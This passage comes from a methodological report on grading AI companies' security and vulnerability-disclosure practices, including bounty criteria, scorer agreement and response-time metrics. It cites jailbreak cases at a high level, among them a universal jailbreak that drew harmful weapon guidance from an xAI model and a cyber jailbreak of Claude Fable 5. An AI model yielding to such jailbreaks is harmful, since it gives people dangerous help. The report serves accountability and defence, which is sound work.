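The scorers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven per commitment, and took each indicator's wording from the commitments. They then decided what evidence would earn a pass. For example, the companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams. Nobody can observe empowerment directly, so the scorers checked whether a company named such a team and whether its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or authority. Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI failed because the only body the scorers found was a Safety and Security Committee formed by its board. This reading of the commitment is literal, but another scorer could repeat it.

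The table below covers the three indicators on model weights and the two on outside reporting. For each one, it gives the key words of the criterion and a near miss.

| Indicator | Key words of the criterion | Evidence that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Model weight cybersecurity practices | "General best practices for cloud security or cybersecurity do not fulfill this commitment" | Cohere followed SOC 2, a general standard for auditing security |
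| Insider threat detection programme | "in relation to their models or AI services" | Salesforce offered insider-threat detection but didn't clearly apply it to its own AI systems |
| Limiting access to weights | "Access control is specific to model weight" | Inflection restricted access to data and code |
| Establishing bounties, contests or prizes | "Company-wide bounty programs do not count" | Scale AI offered prizes for hard exam questions, not for reports of flaws |
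| Including AI systems in an existing bounty | "expands their existing bug bounty to include AI systems" | Apple extended its bounty to its cloud computing system but not to AI |

The exclusions are the most useful part of these criteria. They help scorers decide whether a document that sounds relevant is sufficient evidence, which is usually harder than scoring a company that has published nothing.

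The rubric gives a point for each of the two bounty indicators, although meeting either one was enough to keep the companies' promise. Google kept the promise by extending its existing programme, but got only one point out of two. Inflection set up a pilot bounty and lost the second point because it had no earlier bounty to extend. OpenAI earned both points with a single programme, and the scorers cited the same 2023 announcement for both. The average score for outside reporting was 34.4%, but eight of the 16 companies (50%) passed at least one of the two indicators and so had kept the promise as written. A grader may reasonably give extra credit for doing both, but shouldn't then present the result as the share of the promise that a company kept.

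A promise can be too vague to test even when it has been split well. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed companies for AI Lab Watch, said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies". Wang and colleagues therefore applied a stricter test than the promise's wording, requiring a new bounty to reward reports of model vulnerabilities. Transformer also reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's bounty excluded issues with its models. If the exclusion still applied at the end of that year, OpenAI should have failed at least one of the two indicators and would not have held first place alone.

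One word in a criterion can also change who passes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, one of which required a *public* bounty that covers the model. OpenAI passed that indicator and Anthropic failed, though Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic full marks for bounties. The most likely reason is that researchers had to be accepted into the programme through which Anthropic paid for model flaws.

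### Rules of evidence

Wang and colleagues counted only what a company had deliberately published about itself. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis because, they reasoned, each company then controls its own score. A zero means they did not find enough evidence of a practice, not that the company lacks it.

The researchers first collected each company's main documents, such as technical reports, usage policies and bounty pages. Then, for each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, they asked Perplexity, an AI search service, the same question and read the pages it linked to. Keeping the question the same matters because a scorer who knows one company well will otherwise find more evidence for it. They used Perplexity only to supplement a manual search.

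A rule that accepts only company documents doesn't settle which one counts when two conflict. For example, an announcement might describe a bounty as covering "AI systems", while the programme's terms exclude most flaws in models. The terms are better evidence because they determine whether a researcher gets paid. With that preference written into the rules, a grader could have settled the question about OpenAI's bounty without relying on a journalist.

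Indicators about a particular model applied to each company's flagship as of 31 December 2024. Microsoft's flagship was its own model, Phi-4, although the company also sold access to OpenAI's models. Google's was Gemini 1.0, which is odd because Google had released Gemini 1.5 earlier that year.

The same date was the evidence cut-off. By then, fifteen companies had had at least 15 months since signing, but Apple, which signed in July 2024, had had only about five. A cut-off is also hard to verify without saved copies of the evidence. The scorers passed Microsoft for including AI in its existing bounties, citing a web page that they list as accessed on 24 May 2025. Microsoft may well have had the same terms in December. A copy of the page archived before the cut-off would prove it, but a live page can't.

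### The results

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%. The mean was 53.3% and the median 50.0%.

| Company | All 30 indicators | Model-weight security, out of 3 | Outside reporting, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 2 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 2 | 2 |
| Google | 76.7% | 1 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 2 | 2 |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 66.7% | 0 | 1 |
| IBM | 53.3% | 0 | 0 |
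| NVIDIA | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Salesforce | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Cohere | 43.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Adobe | 36.7% | 0 | 1 |
| Inflection | 36.7% | 0 | 1 |
| Palantir | 36.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Scale AI | 36.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Stability AI | 36.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Apple | 13.3% | 0 | 0 |

Eleven companies have a zero for model-weight security in this table, although Palantir's zero is doubtful. Anthropic was the only company to disclose an insider-threat programme. OpenAI and Microsoft met the other two indicators by describing secure research environments and controls on who could enter them. The scorers accepted that a company might withhold details of such controls for security reasons. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so they thought the others could safely disclose more.

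The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, took the top six places, with a mean score of 74.4% compared with 40.7% for the rest. These companies publish a lot about their models, and the scoring counts only published evidence, so their lead may partly reflect how much they publish.

NVIDIA scores zero for outside reporting here but got full marks from Jones. The scores differ because Jones mostly graded the reporting channel, while both indicators here are about bounties. Neither score is wrong on its own terms, but "outside reporting" is a misleading label for a test of bounties.

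### Yes-or-no scores and graded scales

Yes-or-no scoring gives scorers a single boundary to consider, and Wang and colleagues chose it partly to reduce subjectivity. They conceded that it discards information. For example, Meta, which had stated an intention to detect insider threats but gave no evidence of doing so, got the same zero as Stability AI, for which the scorers found nothing.

A graded scale can record that difference, but it adds more boundaries to argue over. The levels also have to measure one thing. The middle mark in the Cambridge-led review of 2023 mixed two, because scorers could give it either when a practice was half in place or when unclear wording left them in doubt.

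Levels work better when each requires more evidence than the one below. The indicator on access to weights could become this scale.

| Level | What the company has published | Example from the 2024 evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on who can reach the weights, or only general statements about cloud systems, data or code | Inflection's limits on access to data and code |
| 1 | A statement that only staff who need the weights for their work can reach them | None clear from the published reasons |
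| 2 | Level 1, plus a description of how the company enforces the limit | OpenAI's AccessManager, a service that controls access to sensitive resources, including weights |
| 3 | Level 2, plus an outside assessor's finding that the control works | None |

Microsoft is hard to score because it described access controls and logging for its "AI technology", which may or may not include the model weights. The yes-or-no version of the criterion had the same problem, and the scorers passed Microsoft. A better criterion would accept a broader term only if the company elsewhere defines it to include weights.

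Because each level includes the one below, the scale can be scored with three yes-or-no questions. Scorers answer them in order and stop at the first no, so they don't have to pick a score by overall impression.

Adding up points for each level can give companies with very different evidence the same score. Suppose all three weight-security indicators use scales like this, with one point per level. Company A has an independently checked access control and has published nothing else, so it gets 3 points out of 9. Company B has published one unsupported sentence on each indicator, so it also gets 3. If each indicator were instead pass or fail, with the pass mark at level 2, A would score 1 out of 3 and B would score 0. That seems fairer, since B has shown no working control.

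Graded levels suit internal security controls, where the evidence can range from a slogan to an audit. They add little to indicators that a scorer can usually settle by reading one paragraph, such as whether a company promises safe harbour from lawsuits. For the controls, a scorer can publish the level but award the point only at level 2, which preserves the detail without giving points for promises.

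### How often two scorers agree

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 cells, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The whole team then discussed the other 117 and settled on a final score for each.

Raw agreement makes a rubric look better than it is, because two people who guessed would often agree too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the agreement beyond chance the scorers achieved:

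kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The estimate of chance agreement assumes that each scorer passed cells at the final rate of 53.3%. Two people passing cells at random at that rate would both pass 28.4% of them (0.533 × 0.533) and both fail 21.8% (0.467 × 0.467), so they would agree on about 50.2%. Kappa is then (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or about 0.51.

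The result doesn't depend much on the assumption. If one scorer had passed 65% of cells and the other 42%, kappa would be 0.53. If both had passed 40%, it would be 0.49.

A kappa of 0.51 is commonly labeled moderate, though Wang and colleagues described the scorers' agreement as substantial. Some of that agreement may also have been easy to reach, because eight companies passed four watermarking indicators by default, as their flagship models produced no audio or images. If both scorers filled in those 32 cells the same way, they agreed on 331 of the other 448, or 73.9%.

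The 117 disputed cells come to about seven per company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had 25, 24, 23 and 22 passes, so their order could easily depend on how the team resolved a handful of disputes. The 21-pass gap between OpenAI and Apple is much less likely to depend on those decisions. Publishing both scorers' initial marks would let readers see which positions were close.

Agreement between scorers was higher in all three editions of the transparency index. In 2025, Wan and colleagues disagreed on 138 of 1,300 cells. The kappas below use the same assumption about pass rates, but they are rougher for the index because companies could respond to their initial scores before the final ones were published.

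| Scorecard | Scorers agreed | Mean score | Agreement expected by chance | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 75.6% | 53% | 50% | 0.51 |
| Transparency index 2023 | 85.2% | 37% | 53% | 0.68 |
| Transparency index 2024 | 85.3% | 58% | 51% | 0.70 |
| Transparency index 2025 | 89.4% | 41% | 52% | 0.78 |

The gap in agreement is more likely to come from the index's indicators than from how it gathers evidence. In 2025 each indicator had a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. It is also easier to judge whether a company has disclosed a fact than whether it has empowered a team. Since 2024 the index has asked companies to submit reports on their practices, which should make the evidence easier to find. But these reports can't explain much of the gap, because agreement was almost the same in 2023, when the scorers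 had to rely on what was already public.

Wang and colleagues refined their criteria while scoring, as disagreements came up. This is a sensible way to find gaps, but the 75.6% may partly reflect flaws in an unfinished rubric. A grader should try the criteria on a few companies, fix the wording and then score every company afresh. Two people who didn't write the finished rubric should also test it, since its writers may share assumptions they didn't write down. A random sample of 100 cells would be enough to estimate an agreement rate of about 85% to within seven percentage points.

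High agreement between scorers wouldn't make the scores correct. Two scorers who read the same announcement about OpenAI's bug bounty could both wrongly conclude that it covered model flaws.

### Auditing a published table

Arithmetic can expose mistakes in a published scorecard, though it may not reveal which number is wrong. In the conference version of their paper, Wang and colleagues give the average for model-weight security as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. Scoring 16 companies on three indicators produces 48 scores, so both averages are possible, with 8 passes giving 17% and 11 giving 22.9%.

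They also state that eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. That leaves five companies with at most two passes each, for a maximum of 10 passes, or 20.8%, so the 22.9% figure contradicts their description of the results.

The company tables in the full version support the 22.9% figure. Amazon and Google have one pass each, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have two each, which makes eight. Palantir has three more, because the scorers passed it by default on all three indicators since, as far as they knew, it didn't develop frontier models. That makes 11 passes, or 22.9%, with ten companies at zero and Palantir alone on full marks. The 17% figure comes from a summary table in which Palantir still has a zero.

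| Treatment of Palantir | Passes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Fails all three | 8 of 48 | 16.7% |
| Passes all three by default | 11 of 48 | 22.9% |
| Left out | 8 of 45 | 17.8% |

The team probably changed how it treated Palantir between versions and didn't update all of the text. The full version includes two weight-security indicators among those that at most three companies met, while the conference version includes only one. This would make sense if Palantir passed the access indicator by default in the conference version, raising the number of companies that met it from three to four. Leaving Palantir out would be best, because a company shouldn't earn a security score when it has nothing to secure. The average is low in all three cases, so the paper's main finding about weight security still holds.

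The change matters more to Palantir. Its company table shows 14 passes, or 46.7%, but its score in the text of both versions is 36.7%. The higher figure would move it from a five-way tie for eleventh place to tenth, above Cohere. Microsoft's score is also inconsistent in the full version, where the text lists 83.3%, level with OpenAI, but the company table shows only 22 passes, or 73.3%, which matches the conference version.

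The stated mean of 53.3% doesn't quite match the company scores either. The scores in the conference version total 252 passes out of 480, or 52.5%. Adding Palantir's three default passes makes 255, or 53.1%, but a mean of 53.3% needs 256. The abstract gives 54%. These differences are too small to affect any conclusion, but they show that the figures don't all come from the same final table.

After checking the sums, an auditor should compare the reasons given for similar cases. Wang and colleagues failed Cohere on access to weights because the limits it described covered cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools, not weights. They passed Google because it limited access to staff with a business need, and they cited a document about how Google protects its production services. Judging by those reasons alone, the two companies should have had the same result. With Palantir at zero, failing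 both would lower the weight-security average from 16.7% to 14.6%, and passing both would raise it to 18.8%.

Similarly, Inflection passed on bounties with a closed pilot programme, while Cohere failed because it had published too little about its invitation-only one. Inflection may have published more, but the stated reason doesn't show that. Meta's stated reason under access to weights is about insider threats and repeats the entry above it word for word, so Meta can't tell from the table what it needed to publish to pass.

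## Measuring how fast companies respond

A published policy sets out what a company has promised to do with reports, but not how long it takes. Practice can differ widely from the promise. For *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us*, van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij (2023) told 89 Dutch municipalities about the same email flaw. Freedom of information requests showed that half of the 88 municipalities that still existed had a disclosure policy. Those with a policy fixed just under 40% of the flaws, compared with fewer than 30% for those without. Municipalities aren't AI developers, but the result is a good reason to pair any indicator that rewards a promised response time with a measured one.

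### Five clocks

"Response time" can refer to at least five intervals. Each one below is measured from when the finder sends the report to the company.

| Clock | Stops when | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | A person at the company confirms receipt | The company and the finder |
| Assessment | The company decides whether the flaw is real and how severe it is | The company, and the finder if the company shares its decision |
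| Fix | The attack stops working | The company, and anyone who repeats the attack |
| Notification | The company tells affected users, other developers or an authority | The company and whoever it tells |
| Publication | Someone makes the details public | Everyone |

An automated reply shouldn't count as an acknowledgement. The international standard on vulnerability disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147, calls for a meaningful acknowledgement within seven calendar days. Anthropic promises one within three business days, so it could answer a report sent on a Friday evening as late as Wednesday and still meet both limits. A grader should convert every promised response time to calendar days before comparing companies.

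Scorers should also choose carefully when to start the clock. In an earlier round of reports, the Dutch municipalities' joint security service told van Hove and colleagues that it would pass on their warning, but three and a half months later it had not emailed any municipality. Starting the clock at the first contact with the service would have counted the delay against the municipalities, which knew nothing about it.

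Each response time also needs its own score, because a company can do well on one and badly on another. Among the 89 municipalities, van Hove and colleagues found no strong link between replying to a report and fixing the flaw. Some municipalities thanked the researchers but did nothing, while others fixed the flaw without replying.

### When a flaw in a model counts as fixed

Outsiders could check for the email flaw by looking up public settings. But several municipalities removed the risky setting and later restored it, so anyone who checked only once, between those changes, would have wrongly recorded a lasting fix.

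Models are harder to check. The same prompt may succeed once and fail the next time, and a jailbreak the company has blocked may work again when someone rewords it. Piao and colleagues found five vendors that excluded some AI flaws because nobody could reproduce them reliably, and two that said they could not patch them. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes the problem to training, which only approximates the boundary between requests a model should refuse and those it should answer, so a model will always answer some harmful requests.

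A case from June 2026 shows a better way to claim a fix. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on it, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, announced a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens the model's inputs and outputs. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

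A stated pass rate is much more useful than a claim that the flaw is gone. But the announcement doesn't give the number of attempts, or a separate rate for reworded versions of the technique. The remaining 1% could also matter. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that whatever still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

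The number of attempts determines how much a retest can prove. Ten failures in a row are still consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a jailbreak that works 26% of the time. Ruling out a success rate above 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. CNAS wants the US government to reproduce reported jailbreaks along with their variants, and a scorecard could adopt the same idea with a criterion like this one:

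- The tester makes 300 attempts, using the original wording and at least 20 rewordings by someone who hasn't seen the fix.
- None of the attempts produces the harmful content.
- The tester gets the same result a month later, and again on the company's next model.
- The tester also reports how often the model refuses a fixed set of harmless requests.

Attempts with the same wording tend to succeed or fail together, so trying new wordings is more informative than repeating the same one. The last condition prevents a company from passing jailbreak tests by making its model refuse everything. Anthropic acknowledged that its new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

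A grader should also record the date users first became safer, which may be well before the fix. Suspending Fable 5 stopped the attack on 12 June, 18 days before Anthropic announced the classifier, but it also took the model away from everyone.

### Where the timings come from

Graders have four main sources of evidence on speed.

| Evidence | Clocks it can time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test reports | Acknowledgement, and fix if the flaw is real | Usually too few to separate companies |
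| Researchers' accounts | Potentially all five | People with a complaint are more likely to write |
| Bounty platforms' response figures | Acknowledgement, assessment and fix | The company influences which reports count |
| Companies' stated targets | None | They are only promises |

In the best-documented complaint about an AI developer, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. The report included screenshots of several very harmful responses, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. xAI sent an automated reply, but had sent nothing else when Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the episode in August 2026, at least nine months later.

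This is a clear failure to acknowledge a serious report, but xAI may have fixed the flaw without telling anyone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may keep companies quiet, since a record showing that a developer knew of a danger could help someone prove negligence. The silence might then reflect legal caution more than inaction by the safety team. It should still score zero for acknowledgement, because the finder can't tell which explanation is right.

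Accounts are much more useful for comparison when one finder reports the same flaw to many companies. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack that lets someone watching encrypted traffic infer the topic of a chatbot conversation. The researchers began notifying 28 providers in June 2025 and delayed publication until November. They name four that deployed fixes: OpenAI and xAI in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to fix the flaw, and several never answered despite repeated follow-ups.

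xAI therefore tied for the fastest fix on this list a couple of months before it failed to answer Barton-Cooper. The traffic flaw was a problem in how the service sent its responses, while the jailbreak was a problem in the model's behaviour. One mark for xAI's speed would hide that difference, so a scorecard should time the two kinds of flaw separately.

Dates given only by month are too imprecise to test against a strict limit. A report in June and a fix in August could be anywhere from 32 to 91 days apart, so the company could have met or missed a 90-day limit. Graders should ask finders for exact dates.

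An older case suggests that companies generally respond more slowly to flaws in models than to flaws in other software. In 2021 Boucher and colleagues told the makers of four large commercial language systems that hidden or look-alike characters could mislead those systems. They also told nineteen makers of software development tools about a related trick for disguising malicious code. Most of the toolmakers acted, some after prodding, according to the researchers' own account in Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Dynamics of Industry-wide Disclosure*. Of the four language-system makers, only Google had acted by the time the researchers gave a talk on the subject the next year, though Microsoft later began work on a fix.

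The researchers offered three possible reasons: data scientists have a different culture from programmers, large models cost more to rebuild and test, and the press took little interest in attacks on them. Four suppliers are too few to support a firm conclusion, and their systems predate today's chatbots. The case is therefore weaker evidence for scoring any current company than for measuring response times to model flaws separately.

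Reporting one flaw to a dozen developers can take a day or more of filling in forms, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Their tool, FLARE-AI, prepares one report for all affected developers, which would let graders measure each company's response time from the same starting point. It was still a demonstration in July 2026 and delivered reports to only a few organisations.

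Bounty platforms such as HackerOne can display a programme's average time to first response and to resolution. These averages may cover hundreds of reports, far more than a grader could send. But the average time to resolution excludes reports that the company never resolved, and both averages exclude reports made outside the platform. Anthropic's security bounty, for example, directs people to report jailbreaks by email, so its platform averages would not include those reports.

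### Sending test reports

A harmless test message, like those Jones sent in 2024, can only be used to measure how quickly a company acknowledges a report, because there is nothing to fix. Measuring how quickly a company fixes a flaw requires a real one. Van Hove and colleagues had a real flaw, and they could check from outside whether each municipality had dealt with it.

A test that reports a real flaw is also easier to justify, because the company learns something useful. An invented flaw wastes the time of people who handle real reports, and an invented emergency could pull them away from a real one. A grader who wants to test only the inbox can ask a truthful question, such as whether the address accepts jailbreak reports, and tell the company about the test afterwards. But a grader who holds back a dangerous real flaw to send it to every company on the same day leaves users exposed in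 the meantime.

Recipients may pay attention to who sent a report. Around the time of the Dutch reports, eleven municipalities looked up the sender in the national population register. A company that recognises a well-known tester could also answer faster than it would a stranger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to approach personal contacts inside companies to get attention for some of their findings, which most researchers can't do. A grader should therefore send reports through the public channel from an ordinary account, and not follow up through personal contacts.

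The number of reports sent is a more basic limit. Suppose one firm answers 90% of reports and another answers 60%, and a grader sends one report to each. There is a 54% chance (0.9 × 0.6) that both answer and a 4% chance (0.1 × 0.4) that neither does, so the test ends in a tie 58% of the time. It puts the more responsive firm ahead 36% of the time and the less responsive firm ahead 6% of the time.

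| Reports sent to each firm | Better firm ahead | Tie | Worse firm ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0% | 58.0% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 78.6% | 15.8% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 91.7% | 5.7% | 2.6% |

Sending each company ten reports would usually get the order right, but for 16 companies that means 160 reports. The figures in the table also depend on each answer being independent of the others. If nobody reads a company's inbox for a month, all ten reports sent that month will go unanswered, so it is better to spread them over a year. A grader who can send only one report per company should publish the result as an anecdote and leave it out of the total.

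### Averaging the times

Even with complete records, the choice of average can decide which company looks faster. Suppose firms P and Q each receive ten reports. P fixes seven in 5 days and ignores the other three for all 90 days that the grader watches. Q fixes all ten in 20 days. P looks faster by the median, which is 5 days against Q's 20, but Q looks faster by the mean, which is 20 days against at least 30.5 for P.

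| Measure | Firm P | Firm Q | Better firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to fix | 5 days | 20 days | P |
| Mean, leaving out ignored reports | 5 days | 20 days | P |
| Mean, counting ignored reports as 90 days | 30.5 days | 20 days | Q |
| Share fixed within 30 days | 70% | 100% | Q |
| Share fixed within 7 days | 70% | 0% | P |

P's three ignored reports don't affect its median, which would still be 5 days if P never fixed them. They do raise its mean, but the 90 days counted for each is only how long the grader watched. P's mean is 3.5 days plus 0.3 times the length of the observation period, so the two firms' means would be equal if that period were 55 days. A grader who stopped after 50 days would calculate a mean of 18.5 days for P and rate it as the faster firm.

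The share of reports fixed within a time limit is the best headline measure, because an ignored report counts as a failure and doesn't need an invented fix time. The choice of limit still matters, as the last two rows show. A scorecard should set the limit before any data is collected and give the median fix time alongside the share, so that readers can see how quickly a company fixes the reports it acts on.

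The mean and median can also point to opposite conclusions in real data. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) compares how long flaws took to move through CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. The mean was 104.0 days when users had notified the vendor and 98.4 days when they hadn't, but the medians were 60.7 and 73.3 days. The medians fit the paper's conclusion that reports from users speed up the process, but the means don't.

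### Allowing for severity

A single time limit for every flaw rewards companies that fix the trivial ones first. Graders need shorter limits for severe flaws, so they also need a measure of severity that the companies don't control. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a developer has an incentive to understate severity, because a serious jailbreak is embarrassing.

Judgements of severity can differ widely, as they did in the Fable 5 case. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. It classed the jailbreak as minor, but the US government had considered it serious enough to restrict the model. According to CNAS, the severity was still in dispute in late June.

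Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale soon afterwards. It would help graders, but two features could distort a score for speed.

A jailbreak's severity on this scale falls as other tools become able to do the same thing. Anthropic's example is a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score 0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A critical jailbreak could drop to informational while a company delays acting on the report, so graders should use the severity on the day it was reported.

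Secrecy also lowers the score. A technique that is already public gets the maximum score for discoverability, while one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0. This makes sense for judging the immediate danger, but a finder who keeps a technique confidential may get a slower response than one who posts it online. A scorecard could avoid this by basing its time limits on the other three axes (added capability, breadth and ease of use).

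CNAS proposes different axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Unlocks are the dangerous abilities that a jailbreak releases, and diffusion is how many people could obtain or reproduce it. Depth, the main addition, separates a jailbreak that works for one reply from one that lasts through a long conversation or a task the model does by itself. Neither scheme is an agreed standard yet, so a grader should pick one and publish the score on each axis.

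Each level on Anthropic's scale is also meant to be several times more serious than the one below, so treating level 4 as twice as important as level 2 would badly understate the gap. Setting a separate time limit for each level avoids having to quantify that gap.

Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks immediately after confirming their severity, and to set up a team that monitors key reporting channels day and night. The promise is welcome, but Anthropic decides when to confirm severity, so a slow assessment would not break it. A grader should therefore measure response time from when the report arrives.

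### The flood of AI-written reports

AI tools have made it easy to find flaws and even easier to write reports about them. At a July forum on the problem held by the CVE Program (2026), which runs the catalogue, participants described growing numbers of duplicates, false positives and hallucinated flaws. A speaker from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned that overloaded suppliers may struggle to check findings within the expected disclosure timelines. In September CISA ended its weekly roundups of new vulnerabilities as it tried to help companies sort through the "AI-fueled avalanche of bug reports", according to Geller (2026).

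A surge in worthless reports may slow companies down, but it can also make them look faster. Suppose a company receives 100 valid reports and 100 worthless ones each month. It fixes each valid one in 20 days and closes each worthless one in a day, so its mean time to close a report is 10.5 days. If the worthless reports rise to 900, the mean drops to 2.9 days, although users still wait 20 days for every fix.

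Graders should time only valid reports and ask companies to publish how many reports they received and rejected. They should also spot-check rejections, since a company could improve its figures by dismissing real flaws. Anthropic reserves the right to close AI-written reports that are false or theoretical, and requires a working demonstration with every submission. This is a reasonable way to filter out junk, but it means that a vague report sent as a test may rightly be rejected quickly.

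Heavy volume shouldn't excuse every delay, because AI can also help with repairs. A speaker from the bank Capital One told the forum that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes under discussion needed no human changes, though people still reviewed them.

### Legal deadlines as anchors

A scorecard's time limits are easier to defend when they come from an outside source. Four sets of rules now set deadlines for reporting serious problems to authorities, and reporting times drew attention in 2026 after developers were slow to report several incidents. This report takes the EU code's deadlines from a Future of Life Institute summary and the others from the laws themselves.

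| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline for telling the authority | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days depending on severity, then updates every 4 weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution | Voluntary; applies to companies that sign |
| California SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
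| New York RAISE Act | The developer determines that a safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available | Reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 |

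These rules cover different events. The EU code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights. Under SB 53, theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software that companies supply in the EU, such as an app or a coding tool, but largely leaves out services that run entirely on the web. A grader who uses one of these deadlines to score a company should check that the law applied before accusing the company of breaking it.

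An outsider's report of a jailbreak that has harmed nobody would generally trigger none of these deadlines, so the limits for acknowledgement and repair have to come from elsewhere. ISO/IEC 29147 gives the seven days for acknowledgement. For fixes, a reasonable strict limit is 45 days, after which CISA discloses a flaw if the manufacturer hasn't replied. A looser limit is the 90 days common in disclosure policies. The Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to fix flaws "without delay" from December 2027, but it sets no number of days.

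A scorecard could combine these limits as follows.

| Clock | Full points | Half points |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement by a person | Within 7 days | Within 30 days |
| Fix for a severe flaw, confirmed by a retest | Within 45 days | Within 90 days |
| Notification of an authority about a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |

The 30-day figure for a late acknowledgement is a judgement call, and none of these sources gives a limit for assessment. A developer that told the authorities about an incident after ten days would get half points for notification. It would have met California's ordinary deadline but missed New York's if both periods began on the same day. They might not, because New York's begins only when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A grader should count from the day the company first had the evidence, if that date is public.

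## Setting weights and combining the scores

After scoring every indicator, a grader still has to combine the scores into a total, and this step alone can decide which developer ranks first. Suppose three developers have these scores out of 100 on the three groups in the model list of indicators.

| Company | Security process | Model-vulnerability process | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 50 |
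| B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 30 | 70 | 85 |

Company A protects its systems well but handles reports of model flaws poorly. Company C answers reports quickly but has weak protection, and Company B is passable at everything.

### The weighted sum

Most scorecards multiply each score by a scoring weight and add up the results:

total = (w₁ × x₁) + (w₂ × x₂) + (w₃ × x₃)

Each x is a group's score, and each w is that group's scoring weight. The weights add up to 1. With 50% on security process and 25% on each of the other two groups, A's total is 0.5 × 90 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.25 × 50, or 67.5.

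| Scoring weights (security, model vulnerability, response) | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-25-25 | 67.5 | 60.0 | 53.8 | A |
| 25-50-25 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 63.8 | C |
| 25-25-50 | 57.5 | 60.0 | 67.5 | C |
| Equal | 60.0 | 60.0 | 61.7 | C |
| 35-60-5 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 56.8 | B |

A regulator worried about the theft of model weights could defend the first row, and a researcher who finds jailbreaks could defend the second.

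According to the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008), a scoring weight sets the rate at which points in one category can make up for points in another. People usually read it as a statement of importance instead. If security process counts for 50% of the total and response for 25%, a company can offset a 10-point loss on security process with a 20-point gain on response. A grader can test the weights by asking whether that trade would leave users equally safe.

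The number of indicators in each group can also change the scoring weights unintentionally. The model list has five indicators for security process, seven for model-vulnerability process and five for response. If each indicator counted equally, the groups would carry 29%, 41% and 29% of the total, and C's lead over A would grow from 1.7 points to 5.0. To weight the groups equally, a grader has to average the scores within each group before combining the groups.

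### When a strength hides a weakness

In a weighted sum, a strength in one group can offset a weakness in another, which the *Handbook* calls compensation. C comes first under equal scoring weights despite scoring 30 on security process. But quick replies to researchers don't stop a thief from copying C's model weights. Jones's 2024 scorecard was an extreme case, since a contact email and replies would have earned 17 of the 20 points.

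The geometric mean limits compensation by multiplying the scores instead of adding them:

total = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × x₃^w₃

With equal scoring weights, the geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three scores. B now leads with 60.0, followed by A with 56.5 and C with 56.3. The formula also gives companies more reason to improve their weak areas. If C raised its security score from 30 to 40, its geometric mean would rise by 5.7 points, but raising its response score from 85 to 95 would add only 2.1. Either change would add 3.3 points to an equally weighted sum.

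The geometric mean works badly for security, where scores of zero are common, because a single zero makes the total zero. AI Lab Watch (2025) gave 12% of the total weight to a category for how well companies were preparing for extreme security. These were the category's results in July 2025.

| Company | Preparation for extreme security | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
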